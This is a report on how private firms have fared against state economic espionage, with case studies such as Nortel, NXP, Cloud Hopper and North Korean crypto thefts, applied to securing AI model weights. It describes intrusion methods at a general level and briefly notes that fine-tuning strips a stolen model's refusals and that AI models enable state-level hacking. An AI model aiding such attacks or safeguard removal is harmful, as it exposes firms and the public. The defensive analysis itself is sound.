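# How Well Private Firms Have Protected Valuable Secrets from State Intrusion, and What It Implies for AI Labs

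## What are firms protecting, and what can a state do to get it?

State economic espionage is the theft of a company's secrets to benefit a government or that government's industry. The term "state attacker" covers intelligence services, military units and contractors working for either. State attackers have targeted engineering designs, source code, cryptographic keys and research by hacking, recruiting employees or tampering with suppliers. Companies have mostly defended themselves with their own staff and money.

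The question matters more now because a few AI companies hold secrets that foreign governments have strong reasons to want. In past cases, a firm has held its secret (the intruder got nothing of value), contained the break-in (the intruder got in but did not reach the main secret), or lost the secret. In some cases the outcome is still unknown.

### What a thief needs besides the secret

The value of a stolen secret depends on what the thief can do with it. A cryptographic key is the extreme case because the thief needs no factory or engineers to use it. A key may be 32 bytes long, short enough to copy by hand, and whoever has it can read the messages or forge the signatures it protects. Keys are one kind of credential, which is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password or an access token. Because keys are so easy to copy, careful firms keep the important ones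 in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it. An intruder who controls the network around an HSM may be able to misuse the key for a while but cannot copy it.

Stolen designs are harder to use. Turbine drawings, for example, are of little use to a country without a turbine industry. A manufacturing process is harder still, because part of it lies in machine settings and the habits of production workers, and the thief may have to hire some of those workers to understand the files.

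Attackers who steal source code, the text that programmers write, can use it to copy a product and also search it for flaws. A flaw that the maker doesn't know about, and so hasn't fixed, is called a zero-day. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, describes a campaign in which hackers linked to China targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. The hackers could search that material for new flaws in the companies' products, then use those flaws to attack the companies' customers.

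Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who copies them can run the model if they also have its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and some chips. Getting a few thousand answers takes few chips, but a state that hopes to run the model across its economy needs many more. Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to have such a model produce a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The maker's safeguards are of little use on a stolen copy, because nobody monitors what the thief asks and a little further training removes the model's refusals.

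Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how used to train models. They are held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some are compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training recipe is useless to a thief who lacks computing power, data and engineers. To a thief who has them, it may be worth more than any single model, because it improves every model they train afterward. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots usable. Stealing it before publication would not have given the thief a model to run, but it would have given them an advantage in each later generation of models.

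### How an intrusion runs

A break-in over the network usually goes through five steps, and the defender has a chance to stop it at each.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes over 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. Intruders got in by exploiting a software flaw in 32 percent of cases and by voice phishing, or tricking an employee over the phone, in 11 percent. Email phishing, which most office training warns about, accounted for 6 percent. Spies particularly favor routers and remote-access gateways, because those devices rarely run the monitoring software that firms install on laptops and servers.

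The next step is credential theft. An intruder on a router can record its traffic and pick out any passwords sent unencrypted. Elsewhere, intruders steal long-lived tokens and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Either lets them in without a password.

Then the intruder moves through the network from machine to machine, gaining privileges on the way. This stage is hard to see because someone using a real employee's credentials looks a lot like that employee. An intrusion can also begin far from its target. According to RAND, the break-in at LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had existed for more than two years.

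The next stage is collection, in which the intruder finds the secret and gathers it in one place. The last is exfiltration, which is moving the stolen data out of the victim's systems. Size starts to matter at this stage because a firm can set an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes eleven and a half days to get out, while a 32-byte key gets out almost instantly. Frontier models, the most advanced of their time, are terabytes in size.

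The median time between an intruder's entry and discovery, known as the dwell time, was 14 days across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases but 122 days for espionage. Intruders using one Chinese-linked tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many firms delete their network logs after 90 days, so a firm that finds a spy on day 122 may have no record of how the spy got in or what was taken in the first month. These medians are probably too low for the best state attackers, since they exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered.

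### Insiders, suppliers and physical access

A state can steal secrets without breaking into a network by using an insider, someone with legitimate access who takes or passes them on. It can bribe or blackmail an employee, or send its own candidate to apply for a job. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, calculates the risk for a lab that gives 50 employees full access to its weights and is 98 percent sure that each is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, which leaves about a 64 percent chance of a leak.

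This calculation overstates the risk, because it treats any chance that a person is dishonest as a chance that they will steal, and most employees never meet a foreign recruiter. It still shows why the number of people with access matters so much, and why two-party approval, a rule that no single person can carry out a sensitive action alone, is useful. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least two of the 50 are dishonest is about 26 percent, and those two would still have to find each other.

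Supply-chain intrusion means reaching a target through a supplier, contractor or piece of software that it trusts. The standard example is SolarWinds, whose network-management software a Russian espionage group corrupted in an operation that began in 2019. By Nevo's account, about 18,000 organizations installed a backdoor along with a routine update. The attackers then picked more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, Cisco and several US government departments, and worked through these by hand for an estimated 14 months before they were caught. Victims did not have to make a mistake to be exposed, since security teams advise everyone to install updates. Nevo thought machine-learning software was more vulnerable than most to this kind of attack, because it depends on very long chains of other people's code and some of it carries a warning against use in secure environments.

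Attacks that use physical access range from burglary to eavesdropping on equipment. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden device inside that gives a remote attacker control of a computer. Nevo had seen no report of the cable being used in an attack, but was sure that a tech company's staff would plug one in. A side-channel attack is subtler and exploits the physical traces that computing leaves. For example, a chip running RSA, a common encryption method, draws different amounts of power when it squares a number and when it multiplies two, so an attacker who records the power draw can work out the numbers and break the encryption.

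### What a state has that a criminal gang lacks

Criminals can also use most of these methods, including zero-days to some extent. Of the 90 zero-days that Google tracked in 2025, Charrier and colleagues attributed at least ten to espionage groups linked to China and nine to financially motivated groups. They attributed more to commercial spyware vendors than to traditional state groups.

Part of the difference is that a government can order people to hand over the flaws they find, whereas a gang has to find or buy them one at a time. Nevo cited a Chinese regulation that requires any researcher or organization with a presence in the country to report newly found flaws to the state, which he said passes them to its own hackers. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Cybersecurity Dive that China's system for developing zero-days involves industry, academia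 and government.

A state's other obvious advantages are staff and time. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. US spy agencies ran 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Hackers on a state salary can spend a year on one company without needing money from the victim, and they have no fear of arrest at home. A state also has trained spies, telephone networks it can tap, and power over any firm or citizen within its borders, including a supplier's local subsidiary or the parents of an engineer abroad.

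### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study led by Nevo, defines attacker capability by sorting operations into five classes by staff, time and budget, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Each has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), the protection a firm would need to stop it. RAND also interviewed 32 experts to get a rough score for how likely each class is to succeed with each of 38 routes to the weights. The last column below counts the routes on which those experts gave the attacker a better than 80 percent chance.

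| Attacker | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it | Routes above 80% (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1 person with limited expertise | days | $1,000 | SL1 | 0 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | 1 capable person | weeks | $10,000 | SL2 | 0 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | months | $1 million | SL3 | 2 |
| OC4, standard operations of leading states | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | a year | $10 million | SL4 | 9 |
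| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public | years | $1 billion | SL5 | 20 |

These odds assume an average technology company with only SL1 protection, so they are more useful for judging what attackers can do than for judging the risk to any particular lab. They are also averages of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but disagreed a good deal about the two state classes, where much of the evidence is secret.

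Still, the scores show where states have the greatest advantage over criminals. Criminals did well on bribery, extortion and individual zero-days, with odds of 60 to 80 percent on each. States did much better than criminals on methods that need an extensive organization. The odds of a successful wiretap were 20–40 percent for a criminal syndicate (OC3) and 60–80 percent for an ordinary state operation (OC4). The odds of getting a chosen candidate hired were under 20 percent for a syndicate, 40–60 percent for an ordinary state operation and over 80 percent for a top-priority one.

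RAND's headcounts have become outdated faster than the rest. AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals, according to an Anthropic report described in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in a widely used test of finding and exploiting flaws, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Ten people with such tools may now be able to do work that RAND assigned to many more. The same tools also speed up government hackers, according to *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026), so it isn't clear that the gap between states and smaller groups has closed. But states' advantage now depends less on the number of skilled hackers and more on wiretaps, spies and legal power, which AI does not supply.

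For a firm that fears governments, the most important step is from SL3 to SL4. SL3 requires an insider-threat program, tightly restricted access to the weights and two independent layers of security. A company that meets it can expect to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, but has no such assurance against an employee planted by a foreign service or the standard operations of a leading state. The top countries can each run more than 100 of those operations a year. At SL4 the defender has to stop trusting ordinary hardware and software at the critical points, use hardware to limit outgoing data, and build four independent layers. SL5 requires eight layers and a network with no outside connection. Even then, RAND claimed only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations."

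*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading AI companies are at roughly SL3, which would put them below that line. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps RAND's adversary of 1,000 people and $1 billion and gives a first draft of the requirements, with the aim of enabling labs to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

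## How much can the public record tell us?

RAND's odds come from expert opinion. Cases that actually happened are better evidence, but the ones that become public are a skewed sample.

### Why the sample is skewed

Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and the theft then never enters the public record. Firms that do notice have reasons to keep quiet, because the news may frighten customers and invite lawsuits. Some never find out what they lost. When Mandiant investigated the Chinese hacking group it calls APT1, some victims cared more about securing their networks again than about working out what had been stolen.

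Successful defences are even less likely to become public. In April 2012 Mandiant's staff received an email that appeared to come from their chief executive, Kevin Mandia, with a link to details of a press release. APT1 had sent it from a free webmail account, and the link led to a backdoor, but nobody clicked it. This became public only because Mandiant used the email as an illustration in a report it was writing on the group. Most firms would have deleted the email, and few would have known that a state was behind it.

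Some errors in the public record make losses look worse than they were. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a firm that cannot show what an intruder took may have to assume and disclose the worst case. A breached firm may also be quick to blame a foreign government, since being breached by a spy agency is less embarrassing than being breached by an amateur.

An invented example shows how much these biases can matter. Suppose states attack 100 firms and 20 lose their secret. Half of those losses become public, but only one in 20 of the 80 successful defenses does. The public record would then show ten losses and four successful defenses, a loss rate of 71 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. Now suppose the thieves are so careful that only one loss in 50 becomes public. The record would then show an average of 0.4 losses for every four successful defenses, a loss rate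 of 9 percent. So the record probably understates how well firms do against clumsy attackers and overstates how well they do against the best ones.

### Sorting the cases

The four outcomes need somewhat different evidence. A secret counts as held only if there is evidence that a state made a real attempt to steal it. Investigators can call a break-in contained only if they have records that cover the whole intrusion. A secret counts as lost once the intruder has taken it, whether or not the intruder's country managed to use it.

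Many cases belong under "unknown" even though the victim's press release is reassuring. A company may truthfully announce that it found no evidence of theft, but that proves little if the intruder got in long before its surviving logs begin.

A case should count as evidence about state attackers only if a court, a government or a detailed technical report has identified the attacker, and it is known what the attacker was after. The first condition keeps ordinary crime from being mixed in with espionage, and the second is needed to tell whether an intrusion was contained or the secret was lost.

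These conditions skew the evidence toward victims in the United States, where prosecutors bring espionage cases and security companies publish long reports. They also skew it toward theft by employees, because police can arrest an engineer at an airport but rarely a hacker in Shanghai. And they leave out most of what Western governments have done to foreign firms, since those governments do not indict their own spies.

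### Counting espionage

The best-known count of victims is in Mandiant's *APT1* (2013). Mandiant traced a hacking group to Shanghai and concluded that it was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Between 2006 and early 2013, Mandiant saw the group break into 141 organizations, 115 of them in the United States, across 20 industries. In January 2011 alone, the group broke into at least 17 new organizations while still stealing from earlier victims.

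APT1 stayed in a network for 356 days on average, and in one case for 1,764 days (four years and ten months). The average covers only 91 of the 141 victims, because in the other 50 the intrusion was still going on or Mandiant could not tell when it had ended. The average is probably too low, both because it leaves out unfinished intrusions and because the loss of old evidence often hid the true date of entry.

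In the largest theft that Mandiant observed, the group took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organization over ten months. That averages about 21 gigabytes a day, which is easy to miss in a large company's normal traffic. Mandiant could seldom measure the volume of a theft so well. The hackers deleted the archives after sending them out, the victims' monitoring rarely recorded the transfer, and ordinary use of the machines had often overwritten the traces before investigators arrived.

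Mandiant believed that it had seen only a small fraction of APT1's activity. It also warned that the yearly rise in victims might partly reflect its own growth, since a firm with more clients sees more break-ins. The report doesn't count the organizations that APT1 tried and failed to enter, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. The effect of a theft can also be unclear even when the theft is certain. Hackers read the chief executive's email at one wholesale company for two and a half years, during which China negotiated a double-digit cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant conceded that this might be a coincidence.

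Mandiant's annual figures cover many more attackers, but they combine spies with criminals. The median time an intruder spent in a network before discovery fell from 416 days in 2011 to 229 in 2013, according to SecurityWeek, and was 14 days in the 2025 cases. The drop since 2013 doesn't show that firms now catch spies sixteen times as fast, because more ransomware in the sample also brings the median down. Ransomware gangs lock up a firm's data and demand payment, so they have to announce themselves. The 122-day median for espionage is a better guide to how long spies go undetected.

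Who discovers a break-in also matters. Mandiant reported that in 2025, 52 percent of victims found the first evidence themselves, 34 percent heard from an outsider, and 14 percent heard from the attacker. Outsiders raised the alarm in only 15 percent of ransomware cases, so they must have done so in more than 34 percent of the other cases. Many other firms probably had intruders that neither they nor any outsider happened to notice.

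These numbers describe Mandiant's clients. A firm that never suspects an intrusion does not hire investigators, and some of the largest technology companies do much of their investigating in-house. The edition counts attacks by type and industry, but it does not estimate how many firms faced an attack and kept the intruder out.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts public reports instead of clients. Its *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022) listed 152 cases, and a later edition lists 224. Where CSIS could identify the actor and the intent, 54 percent of cases involved attempts to get commercial technology, 29 percent military technology, and 17 percent information about civilian agencies or politicians. Chinese military or government employees were directly involved in 49 percent of them, and 46 percent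 involved hacking.

The CSIS survey deliberately excludes espionage against other countries, espionage against American firms in China, and most smuggling of controlled goods. It also excludes more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of stealing intellectual property, over five times the number of cases on the list. Many of those suits may involve no government, but some probably do. The total depends on where such boundaries are drawn. The Diplomat (2018) published an analysis of 274 documented cases of Chinese espionage since 2000, but it covered the whole world.

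The entries also vary enormously in size. One covers a single engineer with a laptop, while another covers Mandiant's entire finding about Unit 61398, with 115 American victims, half the number of entries on the list. Counted by victim, hacking would make up far more than 46 percent. The list also includes both attempts and completed thefts, so the total doesn't measure either losses or attacks.

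The list is also weak evidence about trends. CSIS found that 69 percent of the cases came to light after Xi Jinping took power, but noted that the US government had also become more willing to blame China in public. Cases fell sharply for less than a year after Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial espionage. That dip seems more likely to reflect a real change in espionage, because journalists and prosecutors are unlikely to have suddenly lost interest.

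### Cryptocurrency, where losses show

The public record of North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts is much closer to complete. An exchange holds its customers' money by controlling secret keys, and anyone who can sign with those keys can move the money. Every transfer appears on a public ledger, so an exchange cannot hide a billion-dollar loss for long. When hackers broke into the exchange Bitget in September 2026, outside security firms watched more than $175 million leave before the worst of the theft, according to Greig (2026), in *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform*.

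Blockchain analysis companies add up these transfers and attribute them to particular groups. The table combines data from two of them, with most of the 2025 figures from Chainalysis and most of the 2026 figures from TRM Labs.

| | 2025 | 2026, to October 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen by North Korea | $2.02 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Share of all cryptocurrency theft, by value | nearly 60% | 85% |
| Largest theft | Bybit, $1.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion |
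| North Korea's other thefts combined | about $0.6 billion | about $1 billion |
| Number of North Korean thefts | 79 | about 40 |

The 2025 total and share come from Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025), and the Bybit figure comes from Fortune (2025). The sums for 2026 are from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026). The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* counts 79 North Korean thefts among 656 incidents of all kinds in 2025. The number of thefts for 2026 is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing TRM's 2026 total by the average loss per North Korean attack. Chainalysis put that average at $185.65 million, according to Lee's *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026).

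One theft dominates each year's total, so the total depends mostly on whether North Korea pulled off a huge one, and a quiet period can be very misleading. In the first half of 2026, thieves of all kinds took $972 million, less than half as much as in the same months of 2025. TRM Labs warned in *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) against reading the drop as a sign of safety, because the only change was the absence of a giant theft. On October 29, thieves took $6.36 billion from Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes, in the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The FBI and several analysis firms attributed it to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that the FBI had also blamed for the Bybit theft.

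The analysts disagree about the size and number of North Korea's thefts, even though they all read the same ledger. TRM's figures imply that North Korea stole about $5.4 billion from 2017 through 2025. Chainalysis's cumulative total at the end of 2025 was $6.75 billion, a quarter more. The number of thefts is even less certain. TRM Labs counts 100 since 2017, while the independent researcher Taylor Monahan, whom the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* cites, counts 263 since 2016. The ledger shows that money moved, but an analyst still has to decide whether it was stolen and by whom. Many of the cases missing from TRM's count are small thefts from individuals and young companies, whereas nobody overlooks the five big thefts that make up $9.1 billion of TRM's $12.8 billion total.

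These counts would be more useful as a share of custodians, meaning firms that hold cryptocurrency for others, but none comes with the number of custodians at risk. TRM Labs refers only to "thousands" of protocols, tokens and smart contracts (programs that hold and move funds automatically), and most of those hold too little to interest a government.

A guessed denominator can still give a rough rate. From January 2025 through October 2026, North Korea took more than $300 million from each of three exchanges, Bybit, Bitget and Binance. If 20 exchanges were rich enough to be worth such an operation, then 20 exchanges over 22 months make about 37 firm-years, and three losses give a rate of about 8 percent a year. With 50 such exchanges, the rate would be about 3 percent. Both denominators are guesses, and even if one of the guesses is right, three losses are too few to give a precise rate.

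This sample is a poor stand-in for other secrets for two reasons. North Korea wants money, so it uses what it steals immediately and publicly, whereas a spy who copies a key to read messages or a design to build an engine leaves no entry on any ledger. Victims can also sometimes recover stolen money. Currency issuers and others froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft, but nobody can freeze a copied blueprint.

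Although thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges are easy to see, successful defenses are still hidden, because nobody publishes a list of the exchanges that North Korea tried and failed to rob.

### What a clean record proves

Many firms have no known loss of secrets to a state. That record is more reassuring the longer it is and the more likely it is that a loss would have become public.

If we assume for now that every loss becomes public, and that each firm has the same independent chance *p* of losing its secret in any year, then the probability of 20 firm-years without a loss (four firms over five years, for example) is (1 − *p*)^20. That probability is about one in a million if *p* is 50 percent, and about 82 percent if *p* is 1 percent. The usual convention is to set the upper limit at the value of *p* that would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^20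 = 0.05 gives 13.9 percent. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of observations, gives 15 percent.

So 20 clean firm-years are compatible with a risk of up to about 15 percent a year, which would give a firm a 56 percent chance of losing its secret within five years. The true risk may be far lower, but a clean record this short can't show that. Lowering the upper bound to 1 percent a year would take about 300 clean firm-years, such as ten firms with clean records for 30 years each.

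Now suppose that only half of all losses become public. The 15 percent ceiling then applies to the chance of a publicly known loss, which is half of *p*, so the ceiling on *p* is 30 percent. In general the ceiling is about 3/(*nd*), where *n* is the number of firm-years and *d* is the share of losses that become public. If only one loss in ten becomes public, the formula gives 150 percent, so 20 firm-years without a known loss put no limit on the risk.

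For a huge theft from a cryptocurrency exchange, *d* is close to one. For stolen designs or source code nobody knows *d*, but Mandiant's figures suggest that it is well below one, because so many victims learned of the breach from an outsider. It is lower still for recent years, because a theft that began last spring may not be known yet. APT1, for example, went on stealing for almost a year on average. Leaving out the latest year of the four firms' record reduces it to 16 firm-years and raises the ceiling from 15 to 19 percent.

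Two of the assumptions also make the firms look more secure than the evidence warrants. Firms that share suppliers, as the victims of SolarWinds did, do not face independent risks, so 20 firm-years may contain much less information than 20 separate trials. A year in which no state made a serious attempt also does not test a firm's defenses. If states tried hard in only five of the 20 years, the clean record amounts to five successful defenses in five attempts, which is compatible with a 45 percent chance of losing the secret in each serious attempt.

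## How did industrial and telecoms firms lose secrets to state hackers?

Four cases that began between 2000 and 2017 show how these thefts happen better than counts of victims do, because each left enough evidence to follow from entry to discovery. The victims were a telecoms equipment maker, a group of American manufacturers and a union, a chip company, and the customers of firms that run other companies' computers.

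### Nortel

Nortel Networks was a Canadian company that made equipment for telephone and internet networks. At its peak in 2000, it accounted for more than a third of the value of Toronto's main stock index. Its business plans and its research on future products were worth stealing.

*Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article from that year, reports that hackers had the passwords of seven top Nortel executives, including the chief executive, and had been inside the company's systems since at least 2000. Brian Shields, a 19-year Nortel veteran who led the internal investigation, described the findings to the Journal. How the hackers got the passwords is not publicly known, but the passwords let them log in and read whatever those executives could read.

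Nortel discovered the breach in 2004, about four years after it began. According to the Journal, an employee noticed that a senior executive seemed to be downloading an odd set of documents, and the executive knew nothing about it. Nortel changed the passwords but did little else, and the intruders stayed for another five years. In 2009 Shields found rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, on company laptops. Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012) reports that they were sending emails and other sensitive data over an encrypted channel to servers near Beijing.

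The hackers took technical papers, research reports, business plans and employees' emails. "They had access to everything," Shields said. Nobody has put a figure on the cost. Nortel filed for bankruptcy in January 2009, but it had also been through the telecoms crash of 2001 and an accounting scandal, so the bankruptcy doesn't show how much harm the theft did. IEEE Spectrum suggested that the hackers might still have had access to the computer systems that other companies bought out of the bankruptcy.

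The evidence that Nortel lost its secrets is much stronger than the evidence that a state took them. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos warned against assuming that the hackers were Chinese just because the data went to a Chinese address, since a hacker elsewhere can route traffic through a computer in China. The Chinese government denied involvement. No court or government has named the attacker, so the case doesn't meet the standard set earlier for evidence about state attackers. It is still good evidence about how a large firm loses control of its network.

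### The American victims in the 2014 indictment

Attribution is firmer for the hacks that led the United States to charge five officers of Unit 61398 in May 2014. Mandiant had identified this Chinese army unit as APT1. The officers were accused of hacking five companies and a labor union, and these were the first US charges against state hackers for this kind of theft. The table is based on the indictment summary in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* (2014).

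| Victim | Its dealings with China at the time | What the hackers allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoa (aluminum) | 2008: a partnership with a state-owned firm | Thousands of emails and attachments, some about the deal |
| Westinghouse (nuclear reactors) | 2010–11: building four reactors in China and negotiating with a state-owned firm | Designs for pipes, their supports and their routing; senior managers' emails about the Chinese firm |
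| U.S. Steel | 2010: trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Names and descriptions of its computers |
| SolarWorld (solar panels) | 2012: a dispute over Chinese panels sold below fair value | Thousands of files on cash flow, costs and production lines; lawyers' advice on the trade case |
| Allegheny Technologies (specialty metals) | 2012: a joint venture and a trade dispute with a state-owned firm | Network credentials of virtually every employee |
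| United Steelworkers (union) | 2012: public disputes over Chinese trade practices | Senior staff's emails about strategy |

Much of this was valuable to one particular reader for a short time. A state-owned company can use the other side's legal advice without engineers, but only if it gets the advice before the case ends. The pipe designs were closer to a typical industrial secret.

The hackers got in by email. About three weeks after Alcoa announced its partnership, one of them sent the company a spearphishing email, a fake message written for a particular target. According to the indictment, he posed as a member of Alcoa's board and disguised the malware as an agenda for the annual meeting. At U.S. Steel, the emails went to employees, including some in the division handling the trade case. Three days after the malware was installed, another officer had a list of the company's computers,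 including those that controlled entry to its buildings, and started looking for vulnerable servers among them.

Prosecutors gave little detail about who noticed the intrusions or when. The union's computers were still contacting the hackers' servers in early 2013, months after the emails were taken. Hackers stole at least 1.4 gigabytes from Westinghouse from 2010 to 2012. The indictment equated that to roughly 700,000 pages, though it would fill only a small fraction of an ordinary laptop's storage.

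If these allegations are true, Alcoa, Westinghouse, SolarWorld and the union lost their secrets. Hackers allegedly took a list of computers from U.S. Steel and passwords from Allegheny, which could have helped them steal more, but the charges don't establish whether they did. In 2016 U.S. Steel told a US trade tribunal that Chinese government hackers had stolen its method for making a high-strength steel in 2011 and that a Chinese rival was using it. It withdrew the claim the following year. Even when a victim can name its attacker, it can have great trouble proving that a competitor used the stolen material.

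The losses are also disputed. Holder called the range of stolen secrets significant (*Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges*), while Alcoa said that as far as it knew it had lost nothing material. China called the charges fabricated. The five officers have never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

### NXP

NXP is a Dutch company that designs and makes chips for cars, industrial machines, phones and communications networks. In 2020 it had about 29,000 employees, some 8,800 of them in research and development. Its chip designs were what a competitor would most want.

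The Dutch newspaper NRC revealed in November 2023 that a hacking group called Chimera had been in NXP's network from October 2017 to early 2020. The hackers started with login details leaked from other companies, including LinkedIn and Facebook, according to Techzine's *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?*. NXP required a second proof of identity, but the hackers got around it by changing the phone numbers on the accounts. They gradually widened their access until they reached the protected servers that held chip designs. NRC reported that they came back every few weeks to check for new material and sent it out in encrypted files through ordinary cloud storage services.

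NXP learned of the hackers through an investigation at another company. In the autumn of 2019 the airline Transavia noticed a break-in to its reservation systems and called in Fox-IT, a Dutch security company. Fox-IT saw that the intruders were connecting from addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters, the Dutch-language magazine Computable reported. If the hackers had not used NXP's network to attack Transavia, NXP might have learned of them much later.

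The hackers transferred large amounts of sensitive data, but nobody has publicly established which designs or software it included, according to van Gerven, in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*. NXP (2021) told its investors that it had become aware in January 2020 of "a compromise of certain of our systems" and that the incident had done it no material damage. It didn't mention China, chip designs or that the intrusion had lasted two years. According to Tom's Hardware, in *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*, NXP also argued that the stolen data was too complex for a thief to copy its designs easily. That is plausible, but a rival chipmaker can learn a lot from a design without copying it, and that kind of loss would not appear in the victim's accounts.

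Chimera, the group that targeted NXP, also attacked more than seven chip companies around Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park in 2018 and 2019, according to *Operation Chimera*, a presentation by CyCraft, the Taiwanese security company that first described the group. In those attacks, the hackers altered the server that checks passwords so they could log in as other people.

The evidence that a single Chinese group carried out both the Taiwanese and European intrusions comes from private investigators. CyCraft's *Threat Attribution* found that 42 of the 67 techniques seen in the two campaigns were identical, and concluded with high confidence that Chimera was behind both. Many of the shared techniques, such as using valid accounts and scheduling tasks, are common among intruders, which weakens that evidence. CyCraft also warned that Chinese groups share tools and methods. Its better evidence is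 that both campaigns used the same program to send stolen files to cloud storage, one of the rarer tools. Fox-IT and its parent, NCC Group, had only "moderate confidence" that one group was responsible for the cases they handled, according to Security Magazine's *Threat group abuses cloud services, targets semiconductor companies, airline industry*.

### Cloud Hopper

Many companies pay a managed service provider to run their servers, email or help desk. The provider's staff need administrator accounts on the customers' networks, so a hacker who breaks into the provider may be able to enter all of its customers' networks. In a campaign that the accounting firm PwC and the defense company BAE Systems named Cloud Hopper, hackers broke into providers to reach their customers' intellectual property.

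PwC and BAE Systems' *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017) describes how a hacking group known as APT10 reached companies through their IT providers. The hackers sent phishing emails to get into a provider and then stole its administrators' credentials. They looked for machines that the provider and a customer shared, because the same logins often worked on both sides. Inside a customer's network, they collected and compressed the files they wanted, moved them back to the provider, and sent them out from there. To the customer, this looked like normal traffic with a trusted supplier.

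The group was targeting providers by 2016 and had probably begun as early as 2014. PwC and BAE Systems started helping victims in late 2016 and published their findings in April 2017, while the intrusions were continuing. They worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to notify providers and affected organizations, so some victims evidently learned of the theft from outsiders.

The campaign reached providers in at least fourteen countries. The hackers took a large amount of data from multiple victims, but no one has published a total, and PwC and BAE Systems thought they had probably seen only a small part of the group's activity. Some customers lost secrets, but the outcome for most of the others is unknown, as is the total cost.

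In 2017 the evidence linking the hackers to China was circumstantial, as SecurityWeek reported in *Operation Cloud Hopper*. For example, their activity followed Chinese office hours. The case became much stronger in December 2018, when the United States indicted two alleged members of APT10. Britain, Australia and New Zealand then said publicly that the group acted for the Chinese government, according to *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center. China denied it.

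### The cases from 2025 and 2026

The chip industry remains a target, but recent attacks on it are less well documented. Between March and June 2025, at least three groups aligned with China sent phishing emails to Taiwanese chip companies and to financial analysts who cover the industry, according to research by the email security company Proofpoint reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks target Taiwan semiconductor industry*. Proofpoint notified all the targets and knew of no successful break-in, according to The Hacker News (2025). The outcome is better treated as unknown, because Proofpoint's main business is filtering email, and an email filter doesn't show what happens on a network afterward. If the attacks did fail, this would be a rare public example of firms keeping their secrets.

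In February 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia" had broken into organizations in 37 countries. Most of the named victims were government bodies, but one was a Taiwanese supplier of power equipment, according to Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026). The group used phishing and known software flaws. Palo Alto Networks did not accuse a particular government.

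Two prominent chip cases of 2026 did not involve hacking. Taiwan indicted a former manager of the chipmaker TSMC for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents, and Nvidia is investigating reports that Chinese intelligence targeted its chief executive.

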